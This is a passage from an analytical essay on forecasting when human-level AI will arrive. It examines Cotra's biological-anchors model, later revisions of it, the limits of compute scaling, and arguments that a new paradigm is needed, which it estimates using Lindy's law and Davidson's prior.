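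A planner can't tell from a loss of 1.81 what the model can do. In this example, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from about 14% to 16%, which doesn't show whether it can now audit a company's accounts. Ability on long tasks is even harder to infer from the loss. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than 1% of such jobs, one that manages 99% finishes 37%, and one that manages 99.9% finishes 90%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like an ability suddenly appearing. OpenAI also used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But on a test of whether a gamble was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had got worse with size, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

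To predict when AGI will arrive, then, a forecaster also needs to know how compute relates to human-level ability. Nobody has measured this relation, because no human-level system exists.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra tried to fill this gap with biology in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and she tried to estimate how much. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has published a summary of her calculation.

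She started with the compute a developer would need using 2020 algorithms. Biology doesn't give a single figure for this, so she weighted six estimates, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
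| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a transformative model takes as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, which is roughly 10²⁷ operations over about a billion seconds. Cotra thought this estimate was far too low. She reasoned that engineers' first versions are usually less efficient than nature's, and that so low a figure would imply a good chance that the computing power used for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, was already enough for a transformative model. She raised the estimate tenfold and gave it only 5% of the weight.

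Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%. They assume a model that performs about as many operations as a brain while taking in the same amount of data, with as many parameters as neural networks of that power usually have. Scaling laws then give the number of examples the model must learn from, but the length of each example is harder to estimate. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Judging a guess at the next word can take less than a second, but judging a plan for running a company may take years. Her short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes of human experience, the medium from there to 12 days, and the long from 12 days to 32 years. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the computation required for training several hundredfold,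 and Cotra regarded the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in the nervous systems of every animal since the first neurons. She assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. If you add the weights in the table starting from the smallest requirement, the total reaches half within the medium-horizon anchor, so her median is near 10³⁵ operations.

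Three trends determine when a developer can afford that. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

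The last assumption came mainly from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom. The most recent needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can tune their methods directly to a fixed image test, but not to a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model.

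Her rates after 2025 work out at 1.32 a year for price, 1.41 for spending and between 1.26 and 1.41 for algorithms. Multiplied together, they make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. The time to reach a target is then

years = orders of magnitude still to cover / log₁₀(annual growth).

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so a target of 10³⁵ was 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. Growth by a factor of 2.5 each year covers 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, so 12 would take 30 years, which gives 2050. Cotra's full model includes the caps, the faster start and the spread of the anchors, and gives a similar date. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports its result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

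Cotra thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because regulation or some other obstacle could delay it. She thought it underestimated the chance by later dates, because over several decades researchers would probably find ways to build transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

### What later data did to the date

Six years later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander reviewed the forecast. He thinks Cotra was right about most of what her contemporaries disputed. AI has improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, and the improvement has been smooth enough to measure. But he thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and he attributes the error mainly to the forecast's growth rates.

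Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a successor to her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while data from Epoch AI show 10.7-fold growth. Most of the difference comes from algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is about 200%, or a tripling. Cotra and Davidson also left out the growing length of training runs. The 3.6 figure is somewhat uncertain, because Alexander gives the same number for Epoch's measured growth in physical compute, before any gain from algorithms, and Cotra's own rates after 2025 come to only 2.5.

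| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to cover 12 orders | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 33 years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth but under 13 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander says the choice between horizon lengths hardly matters on a scale of twelve orders. That is too generous to the original forecast, because the five orders between Cotra's short and long horizons take more than 12 years to cross at her growth rates.

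Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. As AI systems take over more research tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster, and the resulting systems can take over still more. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Without any speed-up from AI, that increase would take ten years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and under four if it grew 10.7-fold. According to Alexander, the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch's data and got about 2030.

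The faster growth explains only about half of that last move. The interactive version of Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for full automation of the economy, and the new growth rates alone move that date up to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. If they could, Davidson's curve implies that full automation is closer than Davidson had supposed. Crox's judgement may be right, but it is hard to check, and it affects the date as much as the measured trends do.

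Alexander calls the model's history encouraging for forecasting, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a date that looks good today. But AGI hasn't arrived, so we can only judge the corrected date against current opinion. We can check Cotra's growth rates against six years of data, but not yet her estimate of how much compute is enough, which she had to take from biology.

### Arguments over the method

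Yudkowsky already thought the exercise was hopeless before any of these data came in. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had already derived dates from the power of the brain. Yudkowsky also expected new methods that no one could express as a percentage improvement on the old ones. Engineers couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 and many could by 1920, but it makes little sense to say that aircraft design became some number of times more efficient in between.

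Cotra's defenders can answer that she needed a weaker link than Yudkowsky supposed. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force route to AGI, and a cleverer method would only bring AGI forward, so the brute-force date works as a loose upper limit. But if deep learning can't produce AGI at any affordable scale, the calculation gives no upper limit.

Yudkowsky argued that AGI should come before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would have decades to look for something better. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up, although deep learning has improved quickly and the new paradigm has not appeared. He sees only two bends in the measured trends, around 2010 and 2024, and doesn't think either amounts to the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to distrust a late median forecast, but it doesn't supply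 a date. It also assumes that researchers who look for a better method for thirty years will find one, and he says elsewhere that nobody is in a position to make that kind of claim about future discoveries.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the forecast in Cotra's long and complicated report mostly restated an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, as it had under Moore's Law, the long-running doubling in the number of components on a chip. If that continues for long enough, even simulating the evolution of animal life becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model was useful once those assumptions were made. This only partly answers the complaint, because the end of a doubling trend is not an unlikely event like a meteor strike. Nostalgebraist also pointed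 out in passing that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one study of image classifiers. Alexander concedes that this is where the forecast failed.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the related problem of overconfidence. Cotra spread her estimate of the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude, but she entered the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values. If she had let effective compute grow by anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold a year, the same 12 orders of magnitude would have given arrival dates from 2032 to 2050, even with no doubt about the anchors. Her actual model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

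A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed a respectable date in advance. On this view, if Cotra had entered a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed another input to compensate. As evidence, the commenter noted that when she shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, in line with the mood around her, she attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation, not to events. Another commenter replied that she'd had little freedom with the crucial input, because she had used the only suitable study at the time. But her 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. We can't know what influenced her, but a model with many adjustable inputs is weak evidence if its author could have seen the answer while choosing them.

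In 2026 a critic raised a further objection to Alexander's half-defence, about averaging. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. If someone multiplies five quantities and gets each one wrong by about a factor of two, the result will typically be off by √5 doublings, which is less than a factor of five. The errors cancel this way only when each guess is roughly right. The critic argued that counting the nervous systems of ancient worms reveals nothing about how to train an AI, and that a procedure that includes such a number gives no reason to trust the others. In reply to similar complaints, Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date.

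Both are right about different things. As Alexander says, dropping the worms barely changes the median. But the remaining anchor still depends on the assumption that a neural network needs about as much computation as a brain, and the other anchors can't support that assumption because they differ from one another by 13 orders of magnitude. A forecaster can reasonably use it as a guess if the forecast is wide enough to allow for an error of a factor of a thousand or more.

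People who supply inputs to the model don't always accept its output either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records predicted some of the inputs Cotra had used. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her model, given their predictions, produces about a 35% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2070. When asked directly, the forecasters gave a median answer of 3.75%. They may have doubted that enough computation would produce such an AI, or may never have worked out what their estimates implied.

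Later modellers have mostly kept Cotra's framework but replaced its biological estimates. The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly publishes timelines, uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated programmer. This at least ties the target to something current systems do. But it replaces a guess about brains with a guess about how long a task an AI must be able to complete before its makers would rather lose their human programmers than stop using AI.

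### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of algorithmic progress, the input that Cotra got most wrong, is still uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the two together would cover 12 orders of magnitude in about 15 years at the slow end of that interval and in a little over nine at the fast end.

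More data may not narrow the range much because, as Alexander notes, the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, AlexNet's score was easy to match and researchers had already found the simplest ways to save compute, while models at the frontier had far more room to improve.

The compute that an improvement saves also depends on scale. The transformer does better than older network designs on large training runs but can do worse on small ones, so an analyst who compares them at a small scale will miss most of the gain. Other improvements, such as settings tuned for one family of models, may not carry over to the next, and counting them makes progress look faster than it is. Multiplying physical compute by one efficiency factor hides these differences. The result is still useful for comparing recent models, but a forecaster who extends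 it over several orders of magnitude assumes that future savings will depend on scale as past savings did.

### When compute growth slows

All of these dates also depend on growth in computing power that can't last. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Alexander's account uses a lower figure of 3.6-fold. Part of the growth came from longer training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

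Growth from longer training runs is close to running out. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would drop to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

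The supply of chips sets another limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than in the 2023 surge. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year while the total supply grew 2.5-fold, its share of the supply would double every year. Starting from 5% of the world's chips, the largest run would need all of them in a little over four years. Companies also want those chips for research and for serving customers, so the fivefold growth would have to stop well before that.

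Spending would reach its limit on a similar schedule. Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP is about $300 billion for the United States. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run and multiplies its budget by 2.5 each year would reach that ceiling in just over six years. Investors might go further, but they would need a reason to believe AGI was close. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments on the same chips.

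In a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord predicted that this slowdown would be appreciable from 2027. That would push a calculated date back by many years. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to the start of 2027, it covers 7.2 of the 12 orders of magnitude. At the same rate, the remaining 4.8 take under five years, which gives a date of late 2031. If growth instead falls to 2.5-fold a year from 2027, they take 12 years and the date moves to 2039. At 1.5-fold, they take 27 years and the date moves to 2054, slightly later than Cotra's original median.

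Davidson's feedback could offset some of this slowdown if AI systems do enough of the research to make up for slower growth in chips. Otherwise, the choice of anchor will become important again. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, underestimating the requirement by a factor of 100 makes a forecast two years too early, but at 1.5-fold growth the same mistake makes it more than eleven years too early. If this method is sound, AGI is therefore most likely to arrive during the years of fast growth, and if those years end without it, forecasters will have a much wider range of dates to consider.

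## The case that a new paradigm must come first

Forecasters can calculate a date for AGI from computing power only if known methods can produce AGI at an affordable scale. Several prominent researchers think these methods can't. They accept that AGI is possible, and at least one expects something like it within twenty years, but they think large language models lack something that more chips and text won't supply. If they are right, somebody has to invent the missing method first, and forecasters have to estimate when that will happen.

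### How many researchers doubt scaling

People who hold this view often cite a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as one about large language models. AAAI's wording is broader, since researchers also scale up game-playing programs, robots and other systems. Since 2022, developers have added human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and software tools to their models, and the wording also leaves unclear whether such a system counts as a current approach scaled up or as something new.

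Fewer than 475 people may have answered the question behind the 76% figure. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and about 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who picked the topic themselves. Of all respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies, and about a fifth were students.

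The 76% also isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail may still expect someone to find a better method within ten years. Grace and colleagues' respondents, a different and larger group, gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and one person could hold both views without contradiction. The 76% is also imprecise, because "unlikely" might mean 5% to one respondent and 30% to another.

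The answers are also getting old. AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when models trained to reason step by step were new. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the report, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been incremental and expensive, and some respondents noted that GPT-5 had not appeared. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Scaling may still fail to reach AGI, but the apparent plateau of early 2025 was poor evidence that it would.

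### What the critics think is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wants to combine it with symbolic methods, which work on explicit facts and rules. Many of AAAI's respondents lean the same way, with 61.8% saying that at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The appeal, according to AAAI, is that a program that applies sound rules to true premises can reach only true conclusions, while a language model's reasoning is merely plausible. A program that contains the rule for addition can add numbers of any length, but a network trained on examples may have learned a shortcut that fails on longer numbers.

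In a related objection, Russell told Live Science that current methods train large circuits, which can represent some concepts only by growing enormous, almost like an incomplete table of memorised answers. As evidence, he cited Go programs that play at a superhuman level but still lose to ordinary players. Amateurs have beaten such programs, but they used a strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses.

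Marcus's critics can reply that hybrids already exist, because chatbots now use calculators and run programs they write themselves. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued in 2026 that current AI systems are no longer really LLMs. If additions like these are enough, the shift that Marcus wants could happen without anyone noticing.

Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text. Marcus presents this as a concession about AGI, but the words he quotes don't go that far, because Altman could expect a much better architecture and still think the present one would also reach AGI, but more slowly.

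Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to keep neural networks but change what they learn. In early 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that scaling up language models alone wouldn't produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks AI needs a world model, a learned picture of how things work that lets a system predict the results of an action before taking it. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses a scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary instead of every pixel of the next video frame. For a car driving past a tree, such a system could predict where the car will go and ignore how each leaf will move.

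LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build such systems. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), a robot running one version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen. But for now, planning with world models works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

The case for LeCun's approach rests partly on how little experience people need to learn a skill. Transformer's reporter had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The AI that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions in simulation. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because a learner driver has already spent sixteen years watching objects move, and Waymo's cars kept adding miles long after they could drive.

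Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has an answer to the first of those points. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that evolution may well have equipped people to see and move, but can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People still learn both from far less practice than a model needs, so he infers that the brain uses some better general principle of learning.

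Sutskever thinks the fundamental weakness of models is that they generalize far worse than people do. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, which would explain why they do so well on tests but, when fixing one bug, bring back another they have just fixed.

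Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research", when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", when companies put their money into one recipe because its returns were predictable. He thinks research has to lead again, since the supply of text is finite and a hundredfold increase in scale wouldn't transform what models can do. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

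Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, focuses on continual learning. A person in a new job keeps learning from experience for years. A language model's parameters are frozen when its developer releases it, so anything it picks up during a task has to fit in the text it is processing. Byrnes argues that a system trained to imitate people can't acquire their ability to keep learning. Such a model can produce what an experienced surgeon would write, but its training gives it no way to turn a year in the operating theatre into lasting skill.

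Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated Byrnes's argument in 2026. One objected that developers no longer rely on imitation alone, because they also update models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. On this view, continual learning is missing mainly for practical and economic reasons. Another reader answered that such training can't turn an imitator into a continual learner, which has to be trained that way from the start. A commenter replied that the real problem is that LLMs lack an architecture built for continual learning. That commenter also doubted that adding one to the largest models would make sense yet, since each customer would need a separate copy and would have to start over whenever the developer released a new version. The same commenter quoted Byrnes, who wrote that he wasn't commenting on whether developers could modify their training to achieve real continual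 learning, though he believed they couldn't. So he stated the step that matters most for forecasting, from "imitation isn't enough" to "LLMs can't be fixed", without defending it there.

Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader connected this problem with Sutskever's, arguing that continual learning is worth little without efficient learning. A worker who needs five or ten demonstrations of a task is useful, but an AI that learned on the job a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000, and nobody would bother to provide them.

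All five critics describe weaknesses that are easy to observe in current models, but none has shown that these weaknesses would survive another thousandfold increase in computing power and the smaller changes developers make every year. Transformer, though sympathetic to the critics, concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. LeCun and Sutskever have also raised money on the premise that scaling isn't enough, though the companies that defend scaling have far more at stake.

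The critics also disagree about how much has to change. LeCun's world models would fit Shah and colleagues' broad definition of the current paradigm, but Marcus's hybrids might not. Anyone asking when "the next paradigm" will arrive therefore has to specify whose version they mean.

### What a trend in current models would measure

If any of these critics is right, a date extrapolated from current trends is for the wrong kind of system. Aircraft speeds show how this can happen. In 1939, after three decades of rapid improvement, a propeller plane set a speed record of 469 miles an hour. An analyst could have extended the curve to predict when propeller planes would pass the speed of sound, about 760 miles an hour near the ground. They never did, because propellers lose efficiency near that speed, and the record for piston-engined planes is still only about 530. But a rocket-powered plane broke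 the sound barrier in 1947.

The analyst's curve would have given a date for supersonic propeller flight, which never happened. But it would also have been wrong to conclude that supersonic flight was a long way off, because the limits of propellers didn't determine how soon another technology would succeed. Similarly, the critics' arguments give a reason to distrust a date calculated from compute, but they don't show that human-level AI will arrive later.

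A trend in language models would still be worth following even if it didn't predict when AGI will arrive. Sutskever thinks companies could earn enormous revenue from models that never learn as people do, and a government might care more about the jobs those models can do than about whether they qualify as AGI. Extrapolation can help predict such effects for as long as the trend lasts.

### Dating the next paradigm with Lindy's law

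In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Alexander tries to estimate when the next paradigm will arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. He first considers how different the new paradigm must be. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well, so any wrong turn came with the transformer or, at the earliest, with deep learning. The last shift as large as the transformer happened nine years ago, in 2017, and the last as large as deep learning happened sixteen years ago, in 2010.

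His estimates follow from a short derivation. Suppose the full gap between two shifts is T years, of which t have passed. If there's no reason to think that the present falls early or late in the gap, the fraction already over, t/T, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next shift comes within x years if T is no more than t + x, or in other words if t/T is at least t/(t + x). The probability of that is 1 − t/(t + x), so

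P(arrival within x years) = x/(t + x).

For a given probability P, the waiting time is x = t·P/(1 − P). With t = 9, the median is 9 years and the 25th percentile is 3.

| Last comparable shift | t | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 0.2 years | 0.7 | 2 | 18 | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 1 year | 3 | 9 | 81 | 53% |
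| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 1.8 years | 5.3 | 16 | 144 | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 6.6 years | 20 | 59 | 531 | 14% |

Alexander uses just the two middle rows and concludes only that someone who insists on a new paradigm should still give it about a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. Many people who believe in LLMs expect AGI to take about that long. He is arguing that "AGI is too far off to worry about" doesn't follow from "AGI needs a new paradigm", and the formula does support him.

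The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the same reasoning famous. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and calculated a 50% chance that it would last between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. The story illustrates the reasoning well but is weak evidence for it, because people retell it, like Wilbur Wright's remark about flight, for its memorable outcome.

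A range of 1 to 81 years is close to useless for predicting a date. The formula gives an 11% chance that no new paradigm will appear by 2100, so hardly anything that happens in a forecaster's lifetime could show it to be wrong. It also gives very long gaps so much weight that the average wait is infinite. The forecast is a statement of ignorance with a single fact about the past added.

Even a very wide forecast can be enough to act on. The planner in the earlier example should take the precaution if AGI has more than a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Over five years, the formula gives a new paradigm a 36% chance with t = 9, 24% with t = 16 and 8% with t = 59. If only half of such shifts would lead promptly to AGI, the chances of AGI are 18%, 12% and 4%, so the planner should act in the first two cases but not in the third. The decision therefore depends on which past event the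 planner counts as the last comparable shift.

We can't make that choice mathematically. LeCun's position suggests counting from the transformer, and Marcus's perhaps suggests counting from deep learning, but someone who thinks AI has to break with neural networks altogether would go back much further. The dates are also uncertain. Deep learning became dominant in about 2012, which would make t 14. Few people in 2017 saw the transformer as a turning point, so the next paradigm may already exist in a paper that most of the field has ignored. If the next paradigm is JEPA, which LeCun described in 2022, it has already been invented.

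One shift may also not be enough to reach human-level AI, and Alexander's argument, which concerns only the next comparable shift, doesn't show that it is. If shifts arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the assumptions behind the formula give a chance of (x/(t + x))² that two will arrive within x years. With t = 9, the chance of two shifts within ten years is 28%, compared with 53% for one, and the median wait is about 22 years instead of 9.

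### Whether more researchers shorten the wait

The derivation treats every year alike, although far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Alexander expects easy discoveries to run out, but says the growing number of researchers roughly compensates for this in most fields. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon contribute to it, he regards the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait.

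Growth in research effort could shorten the forecast considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that effort doubles every five years and that the arrival of a new paradigm depends on total effort rather than elapsed time. The work done since 2017 then equals about 5.1 years of work at today's rate. With effort still growing, the field would repeat that work in 3.9 years, which becomes the new median. The 90th percentile falls from 81 years to about 14. If each discovery also takes twice as much effort every five years, most of that reduction disappears. Nobody has measured either rate for paradigm shifts in AI, because there have been too few to fit a curve to.

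Calling the estimate an upper limit is also too strong because effort on the next paradigm may have grown much more slowly than the field. Most of the new researchers work on language models, and Alexander himself says that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. Sutskever likewise complained to Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. Alexander plausibly expects laboratories to turn to the alternatives within months if scaling stops working, but then the wait depends largely on when that happens, and the nine years since the transformer are little help in predicting it.

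Tom Davidson, whose feedback model made Cotra's dates earlier, had already tried a more careful version of this kind of estimate in 2021. He called it a semi-informative prior, meaning a forecast based on little more than how long people have been trying. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research became an organised field, as one attempt at AGI. He also had to assume a chance of success for the first year, and chose about 1 in 300 based on how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded.

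If that first chance is 1/k and n years have failed, the chance of success in the next m years is

m/(k + n + m − 1).

With k = 300 and n = 70, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%. Setting k to 1 turns the expression into m/(n + m), which is the Lindy formula. Davidson in effect adds 299 imaginary years of failure to the record to represent his belief that AGI was hard from the start. Lindy's law adds none, which amounts to assuming that success in the first year was certain.

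Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years or computing power, instead of calendar years, as the attempts. Both had grown quickly, so the chances rose, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. His figures shouldn't match Alexander's, because Davidson was forecasting AGI itself and Alexander a new method, but comparing them shows how much depends on the starting assumption. AI has had several shifts since the 1950s, which is a reason not to add 299 years of failure to a forecast of the next one, though there is reason to add some to a forecast of AGI, which the field has never produced.

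### Combining the two possibilities

A forecaster who is unsure whether current methods suffice can include both cases:

P = w·F + (1 − w)·G.

Let w be the chance that current methods suffice, F the chance of AGI within the period if they do, and G the chance if they don't. As an illustration, suppose that F is 0.8 over ten years and that w is 0.1, which is one way to read "unlikely" in the AAAI survey. If G is simply the chance that a new paradigm arrives, it is 10/19 with t = 9 and 10/26 with t = 16. The overall chance of AGI, P = wF + (1 − w)G, is then 0.55 or 0.43.

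Someone far more confident in LLMs, with w at 0.9, would get 0.77 or 0.76. This person and the sceptic disagree completely about whether scaling works, but both consider AGI within ten years a serious possibility. Nearly all of the sceptic's P comes from G. If G were 0.026, the figure from Davidson's formula, P would fall to about 0.10. To defend a long timeline, a sceptic about scaling therefore has to argue that the next paradigm is slow to find or insufficient, but most of the public debate is about w.

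Sutskever is unusual in estimating when the system he thinks is missing will arrive. He told Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. With t = 9, the Lindy formula puts only a third of the probability in that range, so he must be relying on more than the time since the last shift. He says he has ideas about how people learn so efficiently, but that circumstances make them hard to discuss in detail. Popper's argument implies that only someone who already has the missing idea could plan from it. Sutskever may have it, but outsiders can't check.

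### From invention to scale

The mixture so far assumes that AGI appears as soon as the new method does. But Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT, which Alexander calls its first commercial success, came five years later. He thinks the next delay would be shorter, because most of those five years were spent scaling up. A laboratory that adopted a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

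The history of research computing gives Sutskever some support. He points out that AlexNet needed two graphics processors and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, so researchers can show that an idea is good without much computing power. In the 1990s, people had good ideas, but their computers were too weak to demonstrate them convincingly. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A laboratory with fifty promising ideas might need a lot of computing power to find out which one is the next transformer.

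A method also needs data and software, not only chips. Language models could start from decades of text already online, but a system that learns by acting in the world needs experience that nobody has collected. Some of that experience takes real time to gather, such as finding out whether a year-long plan worked. Software for coordinating thousands of processors would probably carry over, while tools tuned for transformers might not.

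Five years may also be the wrong delay. It is the time from the transformer to a popular chatbot, which was far short of AGI. If transformers can lead to AGI at all, they have already taken nine years without getting there. With a delay of d years, G in the mixture becomes the chance that the new paradigm arrives within 10 − d years.

| Delay from invention to AGI | P with t = 9 | P with t = 16 |
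|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 5 years | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 9 years | 0.17 | 0.13 |

These figures keep w at 0.1 and F at 0.8. A nine-year delay lowers the chance far more than the choice between the transformer and deep learning does, and nearly half of the probability that remains comes from the 10% chance that current methods suffice. Another reason Alexander expects little delay is that he thinks a new method would take over where LLMs stopped and improve at the same rate. Whether this is likely depends on how earlier changes of method affected the pace of progress.

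## What past predictions of human-level AI show

Nobody can yet score current forecasts of AGI, but people have published dated predictions since 1950, and many of the deadlines have passed. The record of these predictions is mixed, though sceptics often treat it as proof that forecasting AGI is hopeless. The best-known study of the record contained a serious error.

### Turing's game and Simon's chess champion

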